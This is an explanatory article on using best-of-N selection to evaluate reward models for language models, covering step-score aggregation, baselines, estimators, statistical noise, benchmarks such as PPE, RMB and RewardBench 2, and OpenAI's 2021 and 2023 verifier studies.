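# Best-of-N Selection as a Test of Reward Models: The Choice of Policy Model and the Limits of Scoring Only Final Answers

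## How best-of-N accuracy scores a reward model

A language model samples each token (a word or part of a word) from a probability distribution, so it can answer the same question differently each time. It may solve a mathematics problem on some runs and fail on others. A reward model is a second model that takes a question and an answer and returns a score meant to reflect the answer's quality. In reinforcement learning, developers use this score to train the language model to make good answers more likely. In best-of-N selection, which many papers call rejection sampling or reranking, they leave the language model unchanged. It writes N answers, and the system returns the one with the highest score.

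Best-of-N selection can also be used to test a reward model. Researchers take problems with known answers, use the reward model to rank N attempts at each, and count how often the top-ranked attempt is right. The resulting percentage, called best-of-N accuracy, depends on the reward model, the model that wrote the attempts, and the criteria for grading an attempt as right.

### The two models, and how step scores become one score

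The policy model, which many papers call the generator, writes the candidate solutions. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) is an OpenAI study of reward models for mathematics. The researchers used a single fixed policy model at each model size and did not try to improve it, so that differences in the results came from the reward models.

An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to a whole solution. Its training data can be labeled without human graders, because the policy model writes many solutions and a program labels each one right or wrong by its final answer. Lightman and colleagues trained their ORM to predict this label at every token and used its prediction at the last token as the solution's score. They point out that the program mislabels a solution as right when incorrect reasoning leads to the correct answer.

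*VersaPRM* (2025), a paper on process reward models (PRMs) for several subject areas, defines a PRM as a model that gives each step of a solution a score between 0 and 1 for correctness. Labels for individual steps cost far more than labels for final answers. Lightman and colleagues had people mark steps as positive, negative or neutral, and released about 800,000 of these labels.

To rank whole solutions, a tester has to turn the k step scores into one number. The three usual aggregation rules are the product, the minimum and the last score. The product treats each step score as the probability that the step is right, which makes the result the probability that every step is right. The minimum rates a solution by its weakest step. The last-step rule ignores everything except the final score. The rules can disagree completely, as three invented solutions show:

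| Solution and its step scores | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: six steps, 0.95 each | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| B: 0.90, 0.90, 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| C: 0.99, 0.40, 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

The product ranks B first, the minimum ranks A first, and the last-step rule ranks C first despite its dubious middle step. Solution A loses under the product only because it has more steps, a slight bias that Lightman and colleagues acknowledge in the rule they chose. The choice hardly mattered in their test, where the product gave 78.2% and the minimum 77.6%, a difference of three problems out of 500. In *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024), where the step labels came from an automatic procedure instead of people, the product and the minimum both did worse than rules that favor high step scores, such as the maximum. A best-of-N result therefore measures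 a PRM together with its aggregation rule, and the best pairing depends on how the developers produced the step labels. The Qwen study of 2025 bears directly on this point.

### The procedure

The test itself is short.

1. Choose a set of problems whose final answers a program can check. Lightman and colleagues used 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems.
2. Sample N solutions to each problem from the policy model, with enough randomness that they differ.
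3. Score every solution with the reward model, applying the aggregation rule if it is a PRM.
4. Keep the solution with the highest score.
5. Compare its final answer with the reference answer, and record 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
6. Average these values over all problems.

The reward model gives each solution y a score r(y), and c(y) is 1 if y is correct and 0 otherwise. Best-of-N accuracy is the average of c(y\*) over problems, where y\* is the solution with the highest score among the N samples.

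Best-of-N accuracy depends only on how a reward model's scores compare within each problem. Adding ten to every score on one problem and nothing on the next would leave the result unchanged, so the test doesn't measure whether a score of 0.8 means the same thing on an easy problem as on a hard one. Step 5 checks only the final answer, so a flawed correct solution, one whose final answer is right although at least one step is wrong, gets the same 1 as a solution with no errors.

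### Between random choice and perfect choice

A best-of-16 accuracy of 60% means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of random and perfect scoring. If the scores were random, the selected solution would be right as often as a single sample from the policy model, a rate known as pass@1. If the scores always put a right solution first whenever the N samples contained one, the accuracy would be pass@N, the share of problems on which at least one of N samples is right. On a problem that the policy model solves with probability p per sample (its solve rate), pass@N is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.1 and N = 16, random scoring would select a right solution with probability 0.1, and perfect scoring would do so with probability 0.81.

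The recovered share places a result between the two:

recovered share = (best-of-N − pass@1) / (pass@N − pass@1)

Suppose pass@1 is 40%, pass@16 is 80% and best-of-16 accuracy is 60%. The reward model has then recovered a share of 0.5, or half of the gain over random choice that a perfect selector would have achieved. With another policy model whose pass@1 is 55% and pass@16 is 62%, the same 60% accuracy would give a recovered share of 0.71. Random choice gives a share of zero, and the share is negative when the reward model systematically ranks wrong solutions above right ones. The share should be computed from averages over the whole problem set. When pass@N is barely higher than pass@1, the denominator is so small that slight changes in measured accuracy can change the share greatly.

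Best-of-N accuracy is usually compared with majority voting (maj@N), which returns the most frequent final answer among the N samples. Majority voting uses the same samples but no reward model, so a reward model that fails to beat it adds computation without improving accuracy. When the policy model's most common answer is wrong, majority voting fails, but a reward model can in principle still pick out a rare correct solution. Majority voting also requires short answers that a program can match with one another, so it doesn't work for essays or most code.

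In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) define normalized helpfulness, a measure similar to the recovered share. Their benchmark, JETTS, tests language models as judges of other models' answers in mathematics, code and instruction following. Each question has ten responses: nine random samples and one from greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. Normalized helpfulness sets zero at the accuracy of the greedy response instead of at pass@1. This baseline is harder to beat than random choice, which scores −0.193 on their leaderboard. The best reward model scores 0.113 and the best judge 0.177. Moving the zero to random choice would raise the reward model's score to roughly 0.26, though the conversion is approximate because the published figures are averages over datasets and policy models. On either scale, selection missed most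 of the available gain.

### Getting more from a pool of samples

The naive way to estimate best-of-N accuracy on a problem is to draw N samples, record whether the highest-scoring one is correct, and repeat with fresh samples until the average settles. This is wasteful because each observation requires N solutions, and a new value of N means starting again. *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI's paper on a model that answers questions using a web browser, gives a better estimator in an appendix. The paper uses it to average the scores of a second reward model, but it works equally well with correctness.

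Draw a pool of m samples, with m at least N, and score them all. Sort them by reward from lowest to highest, and let c(i) be the correctness of the sample in position i. Now imagine running best-of-N on every possible subset of N samples from the pool. There are C(m, N) such subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. Sample i wins a subset when the other N − 1 members all come from the i − 1 samples below it, which happens in C(i−1, N−1) subsets. The average over all subsets is therefore

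estimate = Σ c(i) · C(i−1, N−1) / C(m, N), summed over i from N to m.

The weights add up to 1, and the estimate is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the true best-of-N accuracy on that problem. The formula assumes that no two samples tie.

Take m = 4 and N = 2, with correctness 0, 1, 1, 0 from lowest to highest reward. There are six pairs. The lowest sample wins none of them, the second wins one, the third two and the highest three. The estimate is 0·0 + 1·(1/6) + 1·(2/6) + 0·(3/6) = 0.5. Best-of-4 on the same pool gives 0, because there is only one subset of four and its top-ranked member is wrong. All four values of N come out of the same four scores:

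| N | Best-of-N | pass@N | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | undefined |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.00 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −1 |

This reward model gets worse with more candidates because one wrong solution outscores everything else, and a larger N makes that solution more likely to appear among the candidates. Researchers call this over-optimization, meaning that stronger selection for an imperfect score also selects more strongly for the score's mistakes. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a blog post on the mathematics of imperfect targets, recommends the pooled estimator for this sort of curve because it reuses the same samples at every N. The estimator's advantage shrinks as N approaches m. At N = m there is only one subset, so the estimate is again a single 0 or 1.

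### Noise from the problem set

A larger pool of candidates reduces the noise from sampling candidates, but not the noise from the choice of test problems. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a sample from a larger unseen population of similar questions and asks how far the score would move with a different sample. For accuracy a on n problems, the standard error is √(a(1 − a)/n). With 500 problems and 50% accuracy, that is √(0.25/500), or about 2.2 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends more than four points in each direction. The standard error is larger for smaller sets. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) applies the same formula to HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and gets a standard error of 4 points.

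Comparing two reward models on the same candidates can make gains of two or three points, which papers often report, detectable with only 500 problems. If each model gets its own samples, one may have more correct solutions to choose from. With shared candidates, the difference is exactly zero on every problem where all N solutions are right or all are wrong, and only problems where the two selections differ in correctness add noise.

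An invented example shows how much this helps. Suppose reward model X scores 53% and Y scores 50% on 500 problems. If the two results were independent, the 3-point difference would have a standard error of about 3.2 points and could easily be due to chance. Now suppose both models ranked the same candidates, and only X was right on 6.5% of the problems and only Y on 3.5%. The standard error of the difference drops to √((0.065 + 0.035 − 0.03²)/500), or about 1.4 points, so the difference is more than two standard errors from zero.

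Miller recommends this kind of inference on question-level differences for comparing language models in general. Zhou and colleagues made it easy for JETTS by computing the responses in advance, wherever the task allowed, and releasing them with the benchmark. There is also little reason to omit the calculation now that software can do it. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that takes a table of per-item results and runs the paired tests, including the paired bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the problems with replacement and recomputes the difference each time. According to the paper, running the library on any public leaderboard would show how many of the rank differences are noise.

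### Curves and fixed lists

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a curve of accuracy across values of N instead of accuracy at one N. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a language model against a reward model that imitates human preferences.) Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), tests correctness with five existing test sets, which cover general knowledge, mathematics, science, code and instruction following. Four policy models each wrote 32 responses per prompt. A best-of-K curve, where K plays the role of N, plots the average correctness of the top-scored response for every K from 1 to 32.

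PPE summarizes the curve with three numbers. The maximum score is the highest point on the curve, and the end score is its value at K = 32. If the end score is lower than the maximum, the reward model was over-optimized, as many were on the Python programming set MBPP Plus. The third number is the expected squared error against the best response in the sample, averaged over all K. When responses are graded right or wrong, the error is 1 if the sample contained a right response but the reward model selected a wrong one, and 0 otherwise, so this number is the average gap between the pass@K curve and the best-of-K curve.

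Frick and colleagues also filter their prompts. They drop those on which a policy model's responses were all right or all wrong, since the choice of reward model could not affect accuracy there. With some exceptions, they also drop prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were right. One reason they give is that a model can guess the right multiple-choice answer despite nonsensical reasoning. The filter concentrates the test on informative prompts, but it makes PPE scores not comparable with accuracy on the unfiltered test sets.

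*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models on fixed lists of responses instead of sampling new ones at test time. It covers helpfulness and harmlessness in chat, where no program can check an answer. Each list has a user's query, one winning response and several losing ones. The responses were written by 14 language models, and GPT-4 graded them on a five-point scale to determine the winners. A reward model passes a list only if it ranks the winner above every loser, and its best-of-N accuracy is the share of lists it passes. This is stricter than judging pairs one at a time. GPT-4o, used as a reward model, got 81.5% of the helpfulness pairs right but only 63.9% of the lists, and the average drop across models was 17.5%. Some of the drop is expected because a model that gets each of two independent comparisons right 80% of the time will get both right 64% of the time.

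Fixed lists extend the test to open-ended answers and give every reward model the same candidates. But every list contains a winner by construction, so the ceiling is always 100% and the score does not measure how much a given policy model would gain from selection. The labels are also less certain, since human annotators agreed with GPT-4 on only about 75% of the helpfulness pairs checked. Responses from different models also differ in style as well as quality, a problem that Zhou and colleagues raise in the JETTS paper about RewardBench, an older benchmark of pairs. The 8-billion-parameter version of the judge Skywork-Critic trailed the 70-billion version by only 4 points on RewardBench. In JETTS, where all candidates for a question come from one policy model, its normalized helpfulness was 0.039, against 0.177 for the 70-billion version. Zhou and colleagues think stylistic cues in RewardBench's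 mixed pairs probably contributed, though they did not isolate the cause.

### Estimating best-of-N from logged answers

The pooled estimator needs a grade for every candidate in the pool. Grades are easy to get for competition mathematics but hard to get when the true outcome is a customer's rating or an expert's verdict. A developer may have only a log with one response per prompt and one observed outcome for each. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this case. The method starts from the standard idea of reweighting, which counts each logged response in proportion to how much more often best-of-N would return it than the policy model alone would.

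Computing that ratio normally requires the probability of the entire response, which commercial interfaces do not provide. With best-of-N, the response's rank is enough. Let F be the share of the policy model's responses to the same prompt that the reward model scores lower. A response is selected when the other N − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability F^(N−1). It could have been any of the N draws, so without ties or repeated responses the ratio is N·F^(N−1). For N = 4, a response at the median gets weight 0.5 and one at the 90th percentile gets 2.9. Estimating F requires extra samples and their reward scores, but no further grades.

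Such weights make estimates noisy, so the method adds a model that predicts outcomes. It averages the predicted outcome of the winner over all subsets of size N from the pool, which is the *WebGPT* estimator extended to handle duplicate responses. It then corrects this average using the weighted prediction errors on the logged responses. The combined estimator is doubly robust, which in this setting means that a poor outcome predictor widens the confidence interval but doesn't invalidate it.

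To check the method, Schweisthal and colleagues stored 512 responses to each of 1,319 test problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, for three policy models, so that they knew the true curves. Their estimates followed those curves closely, and at N = 256 the intervals from reweighting alone were 1.7 to 5.5 times as wide as theirs. The method is weakest when N is large, because the weight then falls on top-ranked responses that a log seldom contains. In simulations, intervals with a nominal coverage of 95% covered the true value about 94% of the time at both N = 8 and N = 256, but their average width grew from 0.052 to 0.455. Where a program can grade every candidate, as in most mathematics tests, the simpler pooled estimator is still the natural choice.

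### Why researchers use the test

The main attraction of best-of-N is its low cost. The direct way to judge a reward model is to train a language model with it and evaluate the result, which Frick and colleagues call prohibitively expensive. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, a blog post about PPE, puts such training runs at hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. In best-of-N, the policy model writes its solutions once, and testing another reward model only requires scoring them. The test can use any collection of problems with checkable answers, and it needs no step labels, even for a reward model that scores steps.

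People also use reward models in practice to choose among sampled answers. OpenAI reports that the best-of-64 version of WebGPT outperformed the version trained by reinforcement learning. When a reward model is used for this kind of selection, best-of-N accuracy comes very close to measuring what matters.

Best-of-n is a looser match for reinforcement learning. Frick and colleagues argue that picking the best of 32 candidates shifts the distribution of outputs about as far as reinforcement learning does. That shift is usually measured by KL divergence, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 2.5 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) at n = 32. OpenAI, however, writes that reinforcement learning typically reached around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, and that best-of-n would need n of about 60,000 to get that far. A reward model may therefore choose well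 among 32 candidates and still fail when training optimizes against it more strongly.

PPE tests directly whether a reward model's best-of-K performance predicts the quality of a model trained with it. Nine reward models were each used to train a model with direct preference optimization, a comparatively light method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and people then voted on the trained models' answers. Athene-RM-70B came first in both best-of-K performance and the vote. InternLM2-20B-Reward came second on best-of-K, but the model trained with it scored 1173 in the vote, no better than the starting model's 1178 given the margins of error. LMArena found that plain accuracy on pairs of human preferences predicted the votes better than best-of-K performance did. It suggests that this is because correct answers are not always the preferred ones, and that best-of-K measures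 may matter more for training methods with a higher risk of over-optimization. Nine reward models and one training method are too few to settle whether this explanation is right.

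## One policy model and many samples: OpenAI's tests of 2021 and 2023

OpenAI first used best-of-N selection in mathematics to get more correct answers from a language model. Two years later, it used the same procedure to compare reward models, and other groups copied the setup. In each study, one policy model produced both the solutions used to train the reward models and the solutions they later ranked.

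### Verifiers for grade-school problems

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of math word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. The GPT-3 models of the time did badly on them, partly because a model that made one mistake could not correct it later in the solution. Scale alone looked like a poor remedy, since a naive extrapolation suggested that an 80% solve rate would require 10^16 parameters, more than 50,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3 model had.

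The researchers therefore trained a second model, which they called a verifier and later papers called an ORM. They first fine-tuned the policy model for only two passes over the training problems, because longer training made its solutions less varied, so 100 attempts at a problem were less likely to include a right one. They then sampled 100 solutions to every training problem and labeled each by its final answer alone. They trained the verifier on these solutions for one pass to predict, after every token, whether the solution was right. A version that predicted only at the end of the solution learned faster at first but soon overfitted, and the token-by-token version overtook it.

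At test time, the verifier chose among 100 solutions to each problem. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter policy model and a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered each problem once. With small training sets, the verifier did not help.

For the 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose with the number of candidates per problem up to about 400, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the fall to wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly, the same over-optimization as in the four-sample example. Choosing the answer by a vote among several top-ranked solutions improved the results. The best number of solutions to include in the vote was three to five with 100 candidates and about 30 with 3,200. The researchers kept 100 candidates as their standard setting because it captured most of the gain with a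 modest amount of computation.

In one of the paper's smaller experiments, a verifier that started from the policy model's weights did slightly better than one that started from the original pretrained model. The researchers suspected that familiarity with the policy model's writing helps a verifier score its solutions. In another experiment, a large policy model with a small verifier did much better than a small policy model with a large verifier. Since even small verifiers worked well, the researchers suggested that a verifier may often use "relatively coarse heuristics" to tell one policy model's solutions apart, instead of checking them thoroughly.

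If so, part of a verifier's skill may be specific to one policy model. Suppose a policy model tends to write long lists of cases when it can't solve a problem. A verifier that marks down long lists will then choose better without checking any arithmetic. The same rule would lead to worse choices with a policy model whose careful solutions list cases. The 2021 experiments could not detect this because the verifier's training solutions were "all written by the model itself", as OpenAI put it in its post about the work, and so were the candidates in the test.

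### Step labels for competition problems

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues measured a reward model's quality by its best-of-N accuracy, reasoning that a more reliable reward model would select a correct solution more often. They wanted to know whether labels for individual steps produce better reward models than labels for whole solutions. A 2022 DeepMind study had found little difference between the two in final-answer accuracy on GSM8K, so they used the harder MATH problems, a stronger base model and far more human labels.

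The large policy model in OpenAI's 2023 test was the base version of GPT-4, with extra training on mathematical text. OpenAI had the model solve MATH training problems, then fine-tuned it on the solutions with correct final answers. This fine-tuning was meant to teach the model to put each step on a new line, without teaching it new skills.

The same policy model generated every solution in PRM800K, the set of human step labels. After filtering, the set covers about 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, and most of these solutions are not typical of the policy model's output. The researchers collected about 95% of the labels in ten rounds. In each round, they sampled many solutions per problem, ranked them with their best PRM so far, sent labelers the top-ranked solutions with wrong final answers, and then retrained the PRM. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of these solutions,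 so labeling them was likely to improve it. Only 14% of the labeled solutions ended in a correct answer, although 73% of the labeled steps were correct.

In these rounds the labelers stopped at the first wrong step, which kept the comparison with whole-solution labels simple. For a correct solution, both kinds of label show that every step is right. For an incorrect one, both show that there is a mistake, and the step labels also show where it is. Lightman and colleagues believe that knowing the location explains the PRM's advantage. On hard problems most solutions contain an error somewhere, so the label "wrong" gives an ORM very little information, and the ORM has to infer where the error is.

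The 12,000 problems included 4,500 from MATH's official test set. That left 500 test problems, chosen at random, for the evaluation. Researchers now call this set MATH-500.

### Results with 1,860 candidates

The policy model generated up to 1,860 solutions to each of the 500 problems. Some problems had fewer because the researchers discarded solutions that had not reached an answer within 1,024 tokens. The PRM scored each solution by multiplying the scores of its steps.

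The PRM's choice was right on 78.2% of the problems (391), the ORM's on 72.4% (362), and majority voting's on 69.6% (348). OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) attributed the result to a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning". That wording is easy to misread, because the rewards did not train the policy model, and the 78.2% came from using the PRM to select among that model's samples.

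The PRM led at every N, and its lead grew with N. Lightman and colleagues note that the PRM regularly found correct solutions to problems that the policy model solved only a few percent of the time, where majority voting would usually fail. Weighting each vote by its solution's PRM score did not noticeably improve the results.

The paper's plot shows how much the results vary across subsamples of the candidates, for N up to 1,000, but not the noise from having only 500 problems. If the two results were independent, the PRM's 5.8-point lead over the ORM would have a standard error of about 2.7 points. The real figure is probably smaller because both models ranked the same candidates, so the lead is unlikely to be due to which problems were chosen. The evidence that the ORM beat majority voting is weaker, since its lead was 2.8 points, or about one standard error on the same cautious assumption.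 OpenAI released the scored samples, so anyone can compare the methods problem by problem.

A more serious difficulty is that the two reward models had different training data. The ORM learned from 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, a set about ten times the size of PRM800K. The PRM learned mostly from wrong solutions that an earlier PRM had ranked near the top, which are the ones most likely to win a best-of-N selection by mistake. Some of its growing lead at large N might therefore come from this choice of training solutions rather than from the step labels. *Let's Verify Step by Step* says that the two training sets are not directly comparable. Training the ORM on PRM800K alone would not have solved the problem, because that set contains few solutions with correct answers.

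### The small-scale ablation

Lightman and colleagues separated these effects with an ablation, an experiment that changes one ingredient and holds the others fixed. Human labels were too expensive, so they used the large PRM to supply the labels instead. The new reward models and their policy model were much smaller, built on base models pretrained with roughly 200 times less compute than GPT-4.

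The small policy model wrote between 1 and 200 solutions per problem. The researchers then trained three series of reward models on identical solutions and varied only the labels:

- a PRM with step labels from the large PRM;
- an ORM with one label per solution from the large PRM;
- an ORM with one label per solution from a final-answer check.

In best-of-500 selection, the small PRM clearly beat both ORMs at every amount of training data. All three models were trained on the same solutions, so neither the amount of data nor the way it was chosen can explain this result. A further experiment showed that the choice of solutions also matters. When the researchers trained mostly on convincing wrong solutions, as they had for PRM800K, they estimated that the labels were about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labels on randomly chosen solutions. The large PRM's lead on MATH is therefore probably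 due partly to its step-by-step labels and partly to the choice of solutions.

The two ORMs differed only in the source of their labels, and the one labeled by the large PRM did noticeably better. The large PRM can mark a solution as wrong when it reaches the correct answer through flawed reasoning, whereas a final-answer check teaches the ORM to reward those errors. Final-answer labels are closer to the usual meaning of outcome supervision, but Lightman and colleagues suspect that such flawed solutions are more common in MATH than in other domains. They lean toward the large PRM's labels as the fairer basis for comparing an ORM with the PRM, but invite readers to decide for themselves.

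This is good evidence that solutions with correct answers but flawed reasoning are harmful as training data. It is much weaker evidence about the reasoning in the solutions the reward models selected, because the test still graded only final answers. The cleaner labels improved the score only to the extent that they helped the ORM select more solutions with correct answers.

In their 2021 paper, Cobbe and colleagues show five hand-picked solutions with the verifier's score for each. One solution reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, and the verifier gave it a low score. Judged only by the final answer, the low score is a false negative, but the researchers comment that it was correct.

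### New exams, same policy model

The MATH problems had been online for years, and some may have been in GPT-4's pretraining data. Lightman and colleagues expected any such contamination to raise all three methods' scores about equally. As a check, they collected questions from exams released after the pretraining data was compiled. These were Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, and the AMC 10 and AMC 12 mathematics competitions. The policy model wrote 100 solutions per question.

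| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The paper's text gives the number of questions as 224, but the question counts in its table add up to 234. Weighting each row by its count reproduces the published totals to within about 0.3 points, so 224 is probably an error.

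The PRM came first on every exam. The ORM did slightly better than majority voting overall, but only because of the AMC questions. It did worse than voting on all three AP exams, by 11 points in calculus, though the individual exams are small and that gap amounts to five questions. The AMC questions were the hardest, and voting did badly on them, presumably because the most common answer was so often wrong.

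Lightman and colleagues conclude that the PRM tolerates "a modest amount of distribution shift". The shift was in the questions, while the solutions still came from the policy model that had written all the training data for both reward models, in the format it had learned for that purpose. The comparison between the PRM and the ORM was fair because both had this advantage, but it did not show how either would do with solutions from a model that makes different mistakes or lays out its steps differently. The 2021 concern about coarse heuristics therefore applied to the new exams as well.

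The ablation came closest to testing this. In it, the large PRM labeled solutions from a smaller policy model, and the labels were good enough to train useful reward models. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because the small model was similar in design to GPT-4 and the large PRM was labeling solutions rather than choosing among candidates.

### PRM800K and other policy models

Other groups soon adopted the test. *Math-Shepherd* (2023), a paper on producing step labels automatically, uses the same 500 problems and the same measure, citing Lightman and colleagues for both. It uses 256 candidates per problem and tests several open-weight policy models. To label a step, its method has a language model continue the solution from that step eight times and counts the step as good if at least one continuation reaches the right answer.

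When the candidates came from a LLaMA model, a PRM trained on these automatic labels beat one trained on the human labels of PRM800K. *Math-Shepherd* offers two explanations, which the experiment doesn't separate. The solutions in PRM800K came from GPT-4 and differed from those of the LLaMA model, and the automatic set was four times as large. The automatically labeled PRM's advantage over majority voting also varied with the policy model. On the 500 MATH problems, it was 5.1 points when LLaMA2-70B wrote the candidates and 1.6 points when DeepSeek-67B did.

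*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) reports a clearer failure. Its researchers trained a PRM on PRM800K to rank solutions by Google's PaLM 2 and found the data "largely ineffective". Even best-of-N selection exploited the PRM's errors. They too suspected that the cause was the difference between GPT-4's solutions and PaLM 2's. They did not test this, and switched to automatic labels produced with PaLM 2 itself.

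In *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024), reward models trained on solutions by Mistral-MetaMath-7b ranked solutions by a stronger policy model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL. The ORM performed worse than it had on Mistral's solutions, and the PRMs brought smaller gains. The paper suggests that a reward model trained on a weak model's solutions may have learned only that model's behavior. That is plausible, but a stronger policy model may also leave less room for improvement, which would shrink the gains even if the reward model scored its solutions equally accurately.

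None of this overturns the ranking that Lightman and colleagues found for their own policy model, but it suggests that their 78.2% came from a well-matched policy model and reward model, and that PRM800K can be much less useful for ranking another model's solutions. Researchers still use the team's 500 problems, but now often with several policy models. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses three, and *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses six.

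## Why the policy model's solve rate changes the score: the choice made for RewardBench 2

A best-of-N score depends on the policy model even when a reward model ranks every policy model's solutions equally well. If nearly all the candidates are right, a random choice is usually right, and if nearly all are wrong, there is usually no right one to find. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) faced this problem when choosing a policy model for a best-of-16 test in *RewardBench 2*, and they deliberately chose a weak one.

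### Policy models that were too good

RewardBench 2 is a benchmark for reward models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In five of these areas, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. Most of the responses come from a pool of 20 language models.

A score on fixed lists like these is useful if it predicts how well a reward model works in practice. To test this, Malik and colleagues ran a best-of-16 test on 113 reward models, using seven other test sets, including GSM8K, MATH and the programming set HumanEval+. They tried Tulu 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct as policy models but found them "too high-performing". So many of the 16 responses were right that it hardly mattered which one a reward model picked. They settled on Tulu 3 8B SFT,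 an earlier version of Tulu 3 8B that was trained only on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) and made more mistakes.

With the stronger policy models, a reward model's score on one test set was only weakly correlated with its scores on the others, whereas with Tulu 3 8B SFT most of the scores were positively correlated. Scores that were mostly noise would also be weakly correlated. Malik and colleagues give no solve rates when they explain their choice of policy model, but a short derivation shows how much the solve rate can affect the score.

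### Two candidates per problem

Take a problem that the policy model solves with probability p, and let it write two solutions. Both are right with probability p², and then any choice is right. Exactly one is right with probability 2p(1 − p), and the reward model picks it with probability a, its chance of scoring a right answer above a wrong one. In the remaining cases both are wrong. Best-of-2 accuracy is therefore

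p² + 2p(1 − p)a.

A single sample would be right with probability p. Subtracting this leaves the gain from selection:

gain = p(1 − p)(2a − 1).

The factor 2a − 1 depends on the reward model, and the factor p(1 − p) depends on the policy model. The second factor is largest at p = 0.5 and is zero at p = 0 and p = 1. The table gives the gain, in percentage points, for two reward models of different quality.

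| Solve rate p | Gain with a = 0.7 | Gain with a = 0.8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 15.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 1.8 |

The reward models are equally far apart in quality in every row, but the measured difference shrinks by almost two thirds when the policy model is very good or very bad. The noise also shrinks, because the two reward models tie more often, but more slowly. Suppose that when exactly one candidate is right, the better reward model alone picks it 20% of the time and the weaker one alone picks it 10% of the time. A test then needs about 240 problems at a solve rate of 0.5, and about 660 at 0.1 or 0.9, for the difference to reach two standard errors. MATH-500 would be large enough at 0.5 but not at 0.9.

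Test sets mix easy and hard problems, so what counts is the average of p(1 − p) over all of them. Average accuracy doesn't determine this quantity. Three invented policy models, each right half the time overall, give a reward model with a = 0.8 very different room to help:

| Solve rates | Average accuracy | Mean of p(1 − p) | Gain with a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on every problem | 50% | 0.25 | 15.0 |
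| 0.9 on half the problems, 0.1 on the rest | 50% | 0.09 | 5.4 |
| 1 on half the problems, 0 on the rest | 50% | 0 | 0 |

If the solve rates p have mean m and variance v across problems, the mean of p(1 − p) is m(1 − m) − v. A policy model that always solves half the problems and never solves the others has the largest possible v for its accuracy, and no reward model can change its results. A tester who chooses a policy model with roughly 50% accuracy may therefore still get almost no signal. It is better to sample several solutions per problem and count how many problems have both right and wrong ones.

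The tester can change the problems instead of the policy model. Frick and colleagues did this when they filtered PPE's prompts, which removed most of those where p(1 − p) is small.

So far a has been the same on every problem, but in practice a reward model may judge algebra well and geometry badly. The gain is then the average of p(1 − p)(2a − 1) with a different a for each problem, so the reward model's skill counts most on problems that the policy model solves about half the time. These problems are fairly easy if the policy model is weak and hard if it is strong. Changing the policy model can therefore change which problems in the test set count most, which may change the ranking of reward models.

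### More candidates and the shape of the ROC curve

With more than two candidates, the single number a no longer determines the result. Let f0 be the probability density of the scores that the reward model gives to wrong candidates, and let F(s) be the share of all candidates, right and wrong, that score below s. A given candidate is wrong with probability 1 − p. If its score is s, it wins when the other N − 1 candidates all score lower, which happens with probability F(s)^(N−1). Any of the N candidates could be the one that wins, so without ties the chance that the pick is wrong is

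N(1 − p) ∫ f0(s) F(s)^(N−1) ds.

At N = 2, this reduces to the earlier formula. At N = 16, the factor F(s)^15 is about 0.2 for a score at the 90th percentile of all candidates and about 0.00003 for one at the median. How a reward model ranks mediocre solutions therefore barely affects the result, which depends almost entirely on whether some wrong answers get very high scores.

Two hypothetical reward models, both with a = 0.8, show how much this matters. The recognizer scores 60% of right answers above every wrong answer but does not separate the other 40% from wrong answers. The eliminator scores 60% of wrong answers below every right answer but does not separate the other 40% from right answers.

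| Solve rate p | Best-of-2, either model | Best-of-16, recognizer | Best-of-16, eliminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.4% | 64.4% | 21.7% |
| 0.5 | 65.0% | 99.8% | 71.4% |
| 0.9 | 95.4% | 100.0% | 95.7% |

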